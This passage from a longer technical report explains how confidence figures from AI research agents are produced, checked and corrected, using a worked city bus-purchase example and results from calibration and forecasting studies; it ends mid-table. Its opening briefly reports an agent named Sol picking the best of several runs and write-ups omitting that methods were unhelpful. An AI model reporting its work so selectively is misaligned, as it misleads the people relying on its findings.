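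Execution and interpretation are harder to separate here than in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, because the methods worked poorly. Newer models that already knew the human method didn't fully match its results either. The two studies still call for different checks, because a careful reader could find the weak inference in the paper that Nguyen reviewed, but would need the research record to discover that Sol had picked the best of several runs. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

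### From a conclusion to advice

A recommendation goes further than a conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee counted "doctors should recommend this therapy" as a broader claim than "patients benefit from this therapy", because researchers may have withheld advice for lack of evidence. To recommend something, an agent has to choose which options to compare, value each outcome, and decide how likely success must be to justify acting.

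Suppose that buying electric buses gains the city 6 million euros if the winter range is sufficient and loses 9 million if it isn't, both compared with buying diesel buses. If p is the probability that the range is sufficient, the expected value in millions is

6p − 9(1 − p) = 15p − 9.

This is positive when p is above 60%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

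If the agent states 85% confidence, the purchase appears to be worth 15 × 0.85 − 9 = +3.75 million. But stated confidence is often too high. If claims the agent makes with 85% confidence are right only 55% of the time, the true expected value is 15 × 0.55 − 9 = −0.75 million, and the city should not buy. If they were right 65% of the time, the agent would still be badly overconfident, but buying would be worth +0.75 million, so the city should still buy.

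The threshold also depends on value judgments that research cannot settle. Suppose the gain of 6 million consists of 4 million in lower running costs and 2 million that the agent assigned to cleaner air. If the council thinks cleaner air is worth 5 million, the total gain is 9 million and the threshold falls to 50%, so a probability of 55% is enough to justify buying. If the council puts no money value on cleaner air, the threshold rises to 69%. Using expected value is also a choice, because a city that could not absorb a loss of 9 million might reasonably want a probability above 60%.

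The agent may also have left out the best option. Suppose the city can borrow a few buses for a winter trial that costs 0.5 million, including the cost of the delay, and reliably shows whether the range is sufficient. The city then buys only if it is, so the trial is worth 6p − 0.5 million, or 2.8 million at a probability of 55% and 4.6 million at 85%. Both values are higher than those of buying at once or choosing diesel. With these figures, the trial is the best choice at any probability between about 9% and 94%, so the agent's overconfidence would hardly have mattered if it had considered a trial.

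A report that gives only the recommendation "buy electric buses, 85% confident" hides the findings and value assumptions behind it. If the report lists the findings separately from the value assumptions, readers can check each in the appropriate way.

| Statement | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The range is sufficient in January, with 85% confidence | Finding | Look at trials on similar routes, and at how often such claims have been right |
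| Running costs fall by 4 million | Forecast | Compare with other operators' accounts and local energy prices |
| Insufficient range would cost 9 million | Forecast | Read the contract and price replacement buses |
| Cleaner air is worth 2 million | Value | Ask the council |
| The city should go by expected value | Value | Ask the council |
| Buying pays above 60% | Arithmetic | Recalculate it from the gain and the loss |

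A bus engineer can then challenge the 85% without taking a position on clean air. A councillor who cares more about clean air can change the value assigned to it and recalculate the threshold without repeating the research.

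## Confidence reported by the model that did the research

In a single pass, the model that did the research also writes the "85% confident" in the bus recommendation. It produces this figure like the rest of its output, by continuing the text in its context, and no program calculates it from the model's past results. Such a figure can still be informative, and often is on short factual questions, but it is less reliable when the model has done a long piece of work first.

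### Where the number comes from

When someone asks a model for a confidence figure, it might work one out then by looking back at the question and answer, or it might report an assessment it already made while writing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by intervening inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it rated short answers to trivia questions.

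The line break directly after the answer was the most informative place. The researchers took the model's internal activity at that point from a question with high stated confidence and inserted it into one with low stated confidence. The stated confidence rose, although the second question and its answer stayed the same. The reverse swap lowered it, and swaps one position later had no such effect. Blocking the model's access to the question and answer while it wrote the rating changed very little. The model therefore seems to assess its confidence mostly as it finishes its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating. These results held whether the model chose a verbal category or gave a number.

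The assessment also reflects more than how predictable the wording was. The probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answer explained about 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while its internal activity at the line break explained 38%. But the answers were only a few words long, so the experiment doesn't show how a model rates a conclusion that depends on dozens of pages.

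Small models often report confidence figures that are nearly useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Newer commercial models do much better on easy questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, without web search. Both got just over 90% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.048 for Sonnet and 0.029 for DeepSeek. Each made fewer than ten mistakes, so these figures are rough.

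Reported confidence also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, confidence in the same answers moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%, so a city that acted only on claims above 80% would sometimes decide differently because of a rephrased prompt.

### Grading with the argument in view

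When a model grades its conclusion at the end of a single pass, its own notes and arguments are still in its context. Seeing even a very short earlier answer of its own can raise its confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again. In one comparison, the second prompt added no new information and either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave the two options, rather than asking it for a figure. Confidence was almost exactly right when the first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, confidence was 21 percentage points too high, and the model never changed its answer. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another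 model.

In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it switched to the right one about 75% of the time. It evidently reread the question rather than simply copying, but what looked like its own earlier answer still counted as evidence.

Research agents leave much more in the context than a one-letter answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied longer work, in which coding agents attempted 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

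| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the finished code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

In one case, the estimated chance of success before any work was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible solution, the grader put the chance at 82%, but the solution failed. Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 17% when it saw three quarters of a run, compared with 61% for finished code. A finished product may look more convincing than work in progress.

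That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before any work had begun. A model's preference for its own work doesn't explain it either. GPT rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code, but Gemini rated GPT's code higher than its own, and the estimates were too high for every combination of grader and code author. The graders had not written the code in the same conversation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse the estimates would be if one model wrote and graded the code in a single conversation.

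### Search raises confidence in wrong answers

Research agents also use tools, and Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that the effect on a model's confidence depended on the tool. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, when it answered directly, when the prompt told it to use a tool, and when it had been trained to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for mathematics.

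The confidence comparison included only questions the model got wrong in all three settings. Otherwise, average confidence could have changed simply because a tool had fixed the easier mistakes.

| Tool and question set | Accuracy: direct | Prompted | Trained | Confidence when wrong: direct | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
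| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search made the model more accurate, but also more confident when it was wrong. Running code made it less confident when it was wrong, even where clumsy use of the tool lowered accuracy. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and pages that share words with the question can look like support for an answer. They did not test this explanation, and the type of question changed along with the tool. Confidence in wrong mathematical answers also remained at 87% or more.

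They describe the search results as showing worse calibration, but confidence on wrong answers alone can't establish that. If the model's average confidence on all its direct answers to Natural Questions was also about 88%, it exceeded accuracy by about 72 percentage points. After search training, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.528, so the overall gap was at most about 53 points. It therefore probably shrank, because accuracy rose more than confidence. But readers became less able to recognise the remaining mistakes by their low confidence.

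Two other results suggest that the model's stated confidence barely changes with the quality of its evidence. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, the trained model got 35% right when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.610. With live web search, it got 76% right, with an ECE of 0.213. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 96% with the Wikipedia copy and 97% with live search.

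### Training a model to report its uncertainty

Xuan and colleagues then changed what the training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. If only correctness counts, a wild guess stated with full confidence costs nothing. Their version requires a confidence figure with every answer. With q as the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is

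right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong answer earns at most 0. Higher confidence increases both the bonus for a right answer, weighted by β₁, and the penalty for a wrong one, weighted by β₂.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the stated confidence that earns the most on average is

q = β₁p ÷ (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

The best confidence to report equals p, the chance that the answer is correct, when the two weights are equal. If the penalty weighs twice as much as the bonus, the best confidence to report for an answer with an even chance of being correct is 33%. The formula therefore rewards accurate confidence only when the weights are equal.

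The gap between the lowest score for a right answer and the highest score for a wrong one also matters. An earlier formula gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score. Under that formula, right and wrong answers both score 0 if the model reports 0% confidence in them. A model that reports its chances accurately scores p² on average, so improving from 10% to 20% correct raises its average score by only 0.03. With equal weights β, the average under the new formula is p + βp², and the same improvement raises it by more than 0.10.

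The experiments fit this calculation. Under the earlier formula, the 3B model's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.091, but its accuracy dropped from 43.1% to 22.3%, a trade-off few users would want. The new formula left ECE at 0.303 and raised accuracy slightly, to 45.5%.

The largest improvements came on SimpleQA-verified, which was not part of the training. These figures are for searches of the Wikipedia copy.

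| Model | ECE with ordinary search training | ECE with the new reward | Accuracy with ordinary search training | Accuracy with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.610 | 0.192 | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.441 | 0.150 | 40.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.287 | 0.106 | 42.2% | 41.8% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 68% comes from the first row. On the two question sets used in training, ECE remained between 0.24 and 0.33. The models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers. Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how the pattern changes with scale.

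### The same comparison in commercial models

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared four larger models with and without their built-in web search. The 783 questions concerned facts from before the models' training ended, so search was not strictly necessary. The figures come from a revised version of the paper with tests from August 2026.

| Model | Accuracy without search | With search | ECE without search | With search | Brier score without search | With search |
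|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Search improved accuracy but worsened both calibration measures in all four models. Kale concludes that search made them overconfident, but the published accuracy and calibration figures make this doubtful. A model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 percentage points on average, since confidence can't exceed 100%. GPT-5's ECE of 0.17 is nearly twice that limit, and the other three models exceed their limits too, though Haiku only slightly. Either much of the error was underconfidence, or the accuracy and calibration figures cover different sets of answers. The agreement across four models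 is some evidence that search worsens calibration, but the size and cause of the effect remain uncertain.

### Ranking is easier than giving a probability

A confidence figure can be inaccurate as a probability and still help a reader decide what to check first. Suppose an agent gives a confidence figure for each of 20 claims about electric buses, and the city later finds out which claims were right.

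| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 85% | 10 | 3 | 30% |

These grades are poor probabilities, with an ECE of 0.40, but they are useful for ranking claims. If the city has time to check only ten claims, checking those at 85% will uncover seven of the ten mistakes, while checking ten at random would uncover five on average. The 85% grade would still mislead the city in a decision like the bus purchase, because it is above the 60% threshold even though only three of those ten claims are correct.

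The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC in the example is 0.70. Replacing 95% with 70% and 85% with 30% would bring ECE to zero and leave the AUC unchanged. Correcting confidence afterwards, which the next section covers, can therefore fix the probabilities without improving the ranking.

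*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found this combination in agents that shopped online, did household tasks in a text game and used simulated websites. All five models were overconfident on every set of tasks, and GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Yet when GPT-5.1 was simply asked for its confidence at each step of the shopping tasks, its final figure had an AUC of 0.86. Matsnev concludes that such scores are useful for ranking but need correction before they are read as probabilities.

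Even the ranking is unreliable. On the simulated websites, the same model and request gave an AUC of 0.42, slightly worse than chance. A high AUC can also have little to do with confidence. In the household tasks, multiplying the confidence figures from all the steps gave an AUC of 0.91, but multiplying random numbers gave 0.92. This happened because failed runs had more steps, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product. Lin and colleagues likewise found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict better than the step number alone.

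In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, estimates made after seeing the finished code had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.58. Estimates made beforehand did slightly better for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, but the differences could be due to chance. Telling the grader to look for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount for working code as for faulty code. This improved GPT's calibration, because its estimates had been too high, but it didn't make GPT better at ranking working code above faulty code. Claude's estimates fell twice as far for faulty code as for working code, which suggests it found some real problems, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

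A model's confidence was also a weak guide in data analysis, which is closer to the job of interpreting results. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read an analysis and predicted how often repeated runs with slightly different reasonable choices would reach a more positive conclusion. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when there was none. Such predictions would therefore give little warning to an agent that had found a pattern in noise.

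### Full reports and the newest models

Little published work measures calibration on complete research reports. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built an agent that attaches confidence scores to claims, but they tested its calibration on separate search questions. They consider it largely infeasible to calibrate open-ended reports directly, because there are no definitive answers to compare them with. On the search questions, the agent's normalised calibration error was 0.34, only slightly lower than the 0.36 they measured for Claude 4 Sonnet. The agent's confidence scores reflect how well the evidence so far supports a conclusion, and the researchers say the scores do not directly estimate the chance that the final answer is right.

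There is also little evidence on models from late 2026. The study by Meyer and colleagues includes recent models and comes closest to grading a report claim by claim. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about well-documented people without using search, and gave a confidence figure for each. Wikipedia supported 83, contradicted 5 and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, so it helped distinguish the two groups, but five errors are far too few to measure calibration.

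A proper test would need about 140 independent claims graded at 90%, enough to estimate their accuracy to within 5 percentage points either way. With six or seven main conclusions per report, as in the study of overstated conclusions, that would take more than 20 reports. The number would be higher still because conclusions in the same report aren't independent.

The researcher would also need reliable judgements of which claims are right. In the biography test, a model labelled 20 claims as contradicted, but human inspection overturned 15 of those labels. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict on 13% of claims, about the same rate as DeepHalluBench's checker on scientific claims. If an agent is right on 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence, that checker will mark only about 80% of them as right (0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.13), and a perfectly calibrated agent will appear overconfident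 by about 10 points.

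## Confidence estimated in a separate step

A separate step can produce a confidence figure after the research session ends. The table lists four ways to do this, and many systems combine them.

| Method | Input | Output | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among runs | The same question, researched several times from scratch | The share of runs that reach each answer, or the spread of their probabilities | Five runs cost five times as much as one | The runs can share an error, which the next section examines |
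| Separate grader | The answer and its evidence | A probability that the answer is right | One more model call, or several if the grader searches | A polished wrong answer can convince it |
| Trained predictor | Measurements from the research record | A probability that the run succeeded | Little per run, but it needs many scored past runs | It can misjudge unfamiliar tasks |
| Statistical correction | A stated probability | A corrected probability | Almost nothing per answer, but it needs past questions with known outcomes | A correction for one kind of question can be wrong for another |

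### Agreement among runs

Suppose ten fresh runs research whether the buses can cover the short routes in January, and eight conclude that they can. That 80% measures how consistently the system reaches this answer, not how likely it is to be right, because all eight runs may have used the same brochure. Someone has to check such percentages against outcomes before treating them as probabilities.

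With longer answers, a program must first decide which ones mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues describe a measure called semantic entropy, which groups answers that imply each other and calculates

entropy = −(sum over groups of s × ln s),

where s is a group's share of the answers. The result is 0 if all ten runs agree, 0.50 for an eight-to-two split and 2.30 if every run gives a different answer.

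If each run gives a probability, the system can average the probabilities. For any question, the average Brier score of the runs equals the Brier score of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. For example, if two runs forecast 90% and 50% and the event happens, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance. The mean forecast therefore never scores worse than the runs do on average, but it only scores better when the runs differ.

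The mean can still be worse than the best run. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run concluded that the site used fixed map images, which are slow to update, and forecast 28%. The other four missed this and averaged about 64%. The mean of all five was 57%, and the name did not appear. The standard deviation of 20 percentage points was at least a useful warning.

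The amount of spread that should count as a warning depends on the system. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy's agent had an average spread of 9.4 points on one type of question. When the agent kept a structured summary of its evidence, the average fell to 3.0 points and accuracy improved. A spread of 5 points would therefore be low for the agent without the summary but high for the agent with it.

Extra runs of the same model soon stop helping. If each of k forecasts has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

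σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k].

Averaging ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 removes only 18% of the variance, and adding more forecasts can't raise that above 20%. Averaging three with a correlation of 0.3 removes 47%. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best combinations used accurate models with different errors. In *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), three models chosen to represent different patterns of behaviour beat a vote among 25 models, with 88% fewer model calls. A weaker forecaster can improve the combined forecast more than a stronger one if its errors are less like those of the rest, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

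### Graders and trained predictors

A separate grader receives the question, the answer and the evidence, and estimates the chance that the answer is right. It can state a percentage, or a program can read the probability that the grader assigns to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Separation alone doesn't make the estimate reliable. The graders in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks hadn't written the code they judged, but they were still far too confident.

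A trained predictor learns from past runs instead. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculated 48 measurements for each run, mostly from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. These describe how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, how the run began and ended, and how long it was. A logistic regression then learned weights for the measurements from runs already marked as successes or failures:

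confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)))

The x values are the measurements, and the weights w and constant b come from the past runs. The version in the table below also drops measurements that add little. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (difficult science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields).

| Source of confidence | SimpleQA: ECE | AUC | GPQA: ECE | AUC | Last Exam: ECE | AUC |
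|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Word probabilities in the last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, statistically corrected | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Trained predictor | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The predictor improved both calibration and ranking. Its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was very low, but a predictor can achieve that on a very hard test just by giving nearly every run a low chance of success. Its AUC there was only slightly better than the other methods'.

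Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, estimated confidence from the model's internal activity instead of its word probabilities. They recorded this activity at the end of each action, averaged it over the run and trained a similar predictor on the result. They tested three small coding models on three kinds of task, and their method ranked runs better than Zhang and colleagues' method in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. With the largest model on database tasks, the AUC was 0.842, compared with 0.743 for Zhang and colleagues' method. Calibration was better in five combinations and worse in four.

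Customers often cannot use these predictors because many commercial models don't expose word probabilities, and even more don't expose their internal activity. The predictors also grade a run as a whole, but a city needs to know which claims in the report are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that a predictor trained on several sets of tasks had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, which was not in its training data. But Lin and colleagues found no study of whether predictors that use internal activity and are trained on factual questions also work on long runs with tools.

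### Correcting a stated probability

The simplest separate step leaves the research alone and changes only the number. Platt scaling, a standard method, uses the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The corrected probability p′ satisfies

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b.

A program fits a and b to past questions with known outcomes. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = 0. A stated confidence of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.20. Multiplying the logit by 0.5 gives 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so the corrected probability is 75%.

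When b is 0, a value of a below 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a value above 1 moves it away. The constant b shifts all the probabilities up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the 85% in the bus recommendation becomes 70%, still above the 60% needed to justify buying. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, it becomes 59%, which is too low to justify buying.

The correction can't improve the ranking, because a higher stated probability always gives a higher corrected one when a is positive. If the agent was more confident in a false claim than in a true one, the false claim still has the higher probability after the correction. This is why the correction in the table above barely changed the AUC on GPQA, even though it sharply reduced the error. A better ranking requires new information about individual answers, such as whether other runs agree.

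The past questions also have to resemble the new ones. Lin and colleagues tested this on an agent that estimated its chance of success after every step. The estimates were about 10 points too low early in a run and about 29 points too high late in it. A single correction fitted to all steps cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the overconfidence at late steps. A correction fitted to a mixture of questions about prices, ranges and grid connections could hide the same kind of error.

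A small amount of data can be enough if it is the right kind. In the same experiment, a correction or simple predictor fitted to 25 past runs was better calibrated than the agent's own estimates in about three quarters of repeated tests. With 200 runs, it was almost always better calibrated. More data didn't improve the ranking.

### How the methods compare for agents

Lin and colleagues compare the main kinds of method by the access they need and their cost relative to a single model run.

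| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1× |
| Agreement among k samples | Text only | k× |
| Word probabilities | Word probabilities | 1× |
| Predictors using internal activity | Internal activity | About 1× |
| Several models or versions of a model | Varies | k× |
| Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate | Varies | 1× to k× |
| Combining confidence from all T steps | Varies | T× |
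| Statistical correction | Varies | About 1× |

The guarantee in the sixth row means, for example, that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. It normally assumes that past and new cases are interchangeable, which isn't true of steps that depend on earlier steps.

Sampling five times at every step of a 60-step run requires 300 model calls instead of 60. Matsnev concludes that asking the model for its confidence is the only practical option for agents that use commercial models and must respond quickly. This argument is weaker for a city making one expensive decision, because it can wait for five complete reports. Repeating a run is riskier if the agent sends messages or deletes files.

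Lin and colleagues also tested some methods that need little compute. In the table, ECE is calculated over the estimates from all steps, and the last row shows the results of predicting success from the step number alone. HotpotQA contains linked factual questions, and ALFWorld is the text game of household tasks.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B: ECE | AUC | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B: ECE | AUC | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | AUC |
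|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| The same, corrected | 0.028 | 0.588 | 0.008 | 0.549 | under 0.001 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.630 | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.562 | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

Llama's corrected estimates had almost no calibration error, but they could not help rank runs by their chance of success. Its stated confidence was higher on average in runs that failed, and the correction could flatten the estimates but not reverse their order. Nearly every estimate became 11%, the share of estimates that came from successful runs. About 32% of the runs succeeded, but failed runs lasted longer and so produced more of the estimates. Their length also made the step number the best guide to whether a run would succeed in ALFWorld. With Gemini 3.1 Pro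 on the HotpotQA questions, where runs were short, the step number was useless and the agent's stated confidence ranked runs better.

### Evidence from forecasting

Forecasting gives the clearest evidence on estimating confidence in a separate step, because every question eventually gets an answer. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang et al., 2024) describes an early staged system. It split each question into sub-questions, searched the news, removed irrelevant articles and summarised the rest. Two versions of GPT-4 then made three forecasts each, and the system discarded extreme values and averaged the remaining forecasts.

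On 914 questions, the system's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting sites. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Removing the version of GPT-4 trained on good forecasts worsened the system's score to 0.186, and removing the news search as well worsened it to 0.206. The system was already well calibrated, and standard corrections did not improve it.

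Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a later system from the investment firm Bridgewater, which works in three stages:

1. Ten agents search independently, and each gives a probability with its reasoning.
2. A supervisor model reads the reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs its own searches to settle them. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean of the ten.
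3. Platt scaling adjusts the result, with a = √3 (about 1.73) and b = 0.

They compared it with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. They also used prices from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The table gives Brier scores. The first two columns cover question sets from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and the third covers questions from busy markets.

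| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | ForecastBench, 602 questions | Busy markets, 1,610 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (median) | 0.145 | 0.151 | – |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.111 | 0.115 | – |
| Market price | – | – | 0.111 |
| OpenAI's o3, the system's main model | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.126 |

The small lead over superforecasters could be due to chance. The market price was more accurate than the system, but combining the two gave a score of 0.106, slightly better than the price alone.

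The next table shows the effect of adding or changing each stage, using the 498 questions.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that reads the forecasts but can't search | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten forecasts, corrected | 0.1076 |

Search, averaging and correction all helped. A supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than a plain average, and Alur and colleagues found that such supervisors gave too much weight to outlying opinions. A supervisor that also searched beat the average by only 0.0015, which is too small to trust because the score for a single forecast differed by 0.0017 between two of their tests. The corrected average scored the same as the full system, so the published results don't show that the supervisor adds anything after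 the correction.

The correction raised confidence by moving forecasts away from 50%. With a = √3, a forecast of 60% becomes 67%, one of 90% becomes 98%, and one of 40% becomes 33%. It was needed because the original forecasts were too close to 50%, which Alur and colleagues attribute to the way developers train models. Averaging may also contribute, because each run finds only part of the evidence, and the mean is then less confident than a forecast based on all of it would be. The same correction would worsen the estimates of the overconfident agents in the previous section, whose stated 90% should be lowered.

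Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their questions. Fitting it to similar questions gave almost the same score, 0.1071. Fitting it to a different set of questions, published by Halawi and colleagues, gave a score of 0.1104 and achieved only about half the improvement.

Murphy's agent has the strongest result among the 2026 forecasting studies here. It updates a written summary of the evidence and a probability after each search. On 400 past questions, it scored 73.3 on the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% earns 50. Three leading rivals scored between 69.3 and 70.8, though two of them answered only half of the questions. A baseline with no language model, which used market prices and historical frequencies, scored 69.9. The agent's lead over this baseline was clear on questions about statistical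 series, but could be due to chance on market questions.

In Murphy's results, averaging several runs helped more clearly than separate confidence steps did. In preliminary tests, a supervisor modelled on the AIA Forecaster's did worse than the mean. Correction brought small gains with Kimi K2.5 and no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Murphy also tried calculating the probability outside the agent. For each search result, separate model calls rated from 0 to 10 how typical it would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it were not. A program then applied Bayes' rule, adding the logarithm of the ratio of the two ratings to the logit of the current probability. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the agent's own running estimate from the same evidence. A separate calculation can therefore be worse than the agent's own judgement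 if its inputs are poor.

### From forecasts to advice

Unlike a forecasting question, advice about buses often has no deadline and no rule for deciding whether it was right. If the city buys diesel buses, it will never find out whether the electric ones could have covered the routes. If the city follows the agent's advice, it sees outcomes only for purchases the agent recommended, so it can't learn how often the agent wrongly advises against buying. The AIA Forecaster's tests covered only unconditional yes-or-no events, while "if we buy these buses, will they cover the routes?" is conditional.

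Outcomes also come slowly. It takes about 60 independent outcomes to check, to within 10 percentage points, whether claims graded at 80% are right 80% of the time. A city that orders buses once a year would need 60 years. The model, its instructions and its search tool would change long before then, and each change can make the old values of a and b wrong.

Forecasting systems also often have a market price to start from. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it. There is no market price for whether 40 electric buses suit a particular depot.

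Some claims in the advice can be checked soon enough to be useful. The city will know by June whether the utility has connected the depot, and other cities already know how far their buses ran last January. A company that advises many cities could have its agent assign probabilities to such results before seeing them, then fit a correction to those probabilities for each kind of claim. It would have to keep the answers out of the agent's search results, which is difficult. In one of Alur and colleagues' tests, a search limited to information from before late July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025. The correction would apply to claims about range, cost or delivery dates, but not to value judgements such as how much cleaner air is worth.

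## Review in the same session, in a fresh session and by another model

The city can't wait for outcomes before it orders buses, so a person or a model has to check the draft report for mistakes. The program that runs the agent can ask the model to review the draft in the session that produced it, send the draft to the same model in a fresh session, or send it to a different model.

Suppose the agent's notes list the manufacturer's mild-day range of 250 km as a winter figure, and the draft repeats the mistake. Whether a reviewer catches the error depends on what the reviewer receives and how much it has in common with the author.

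| Reviewer | What it sees | Mistakes it is likely to share with the author |
|---|---|---|
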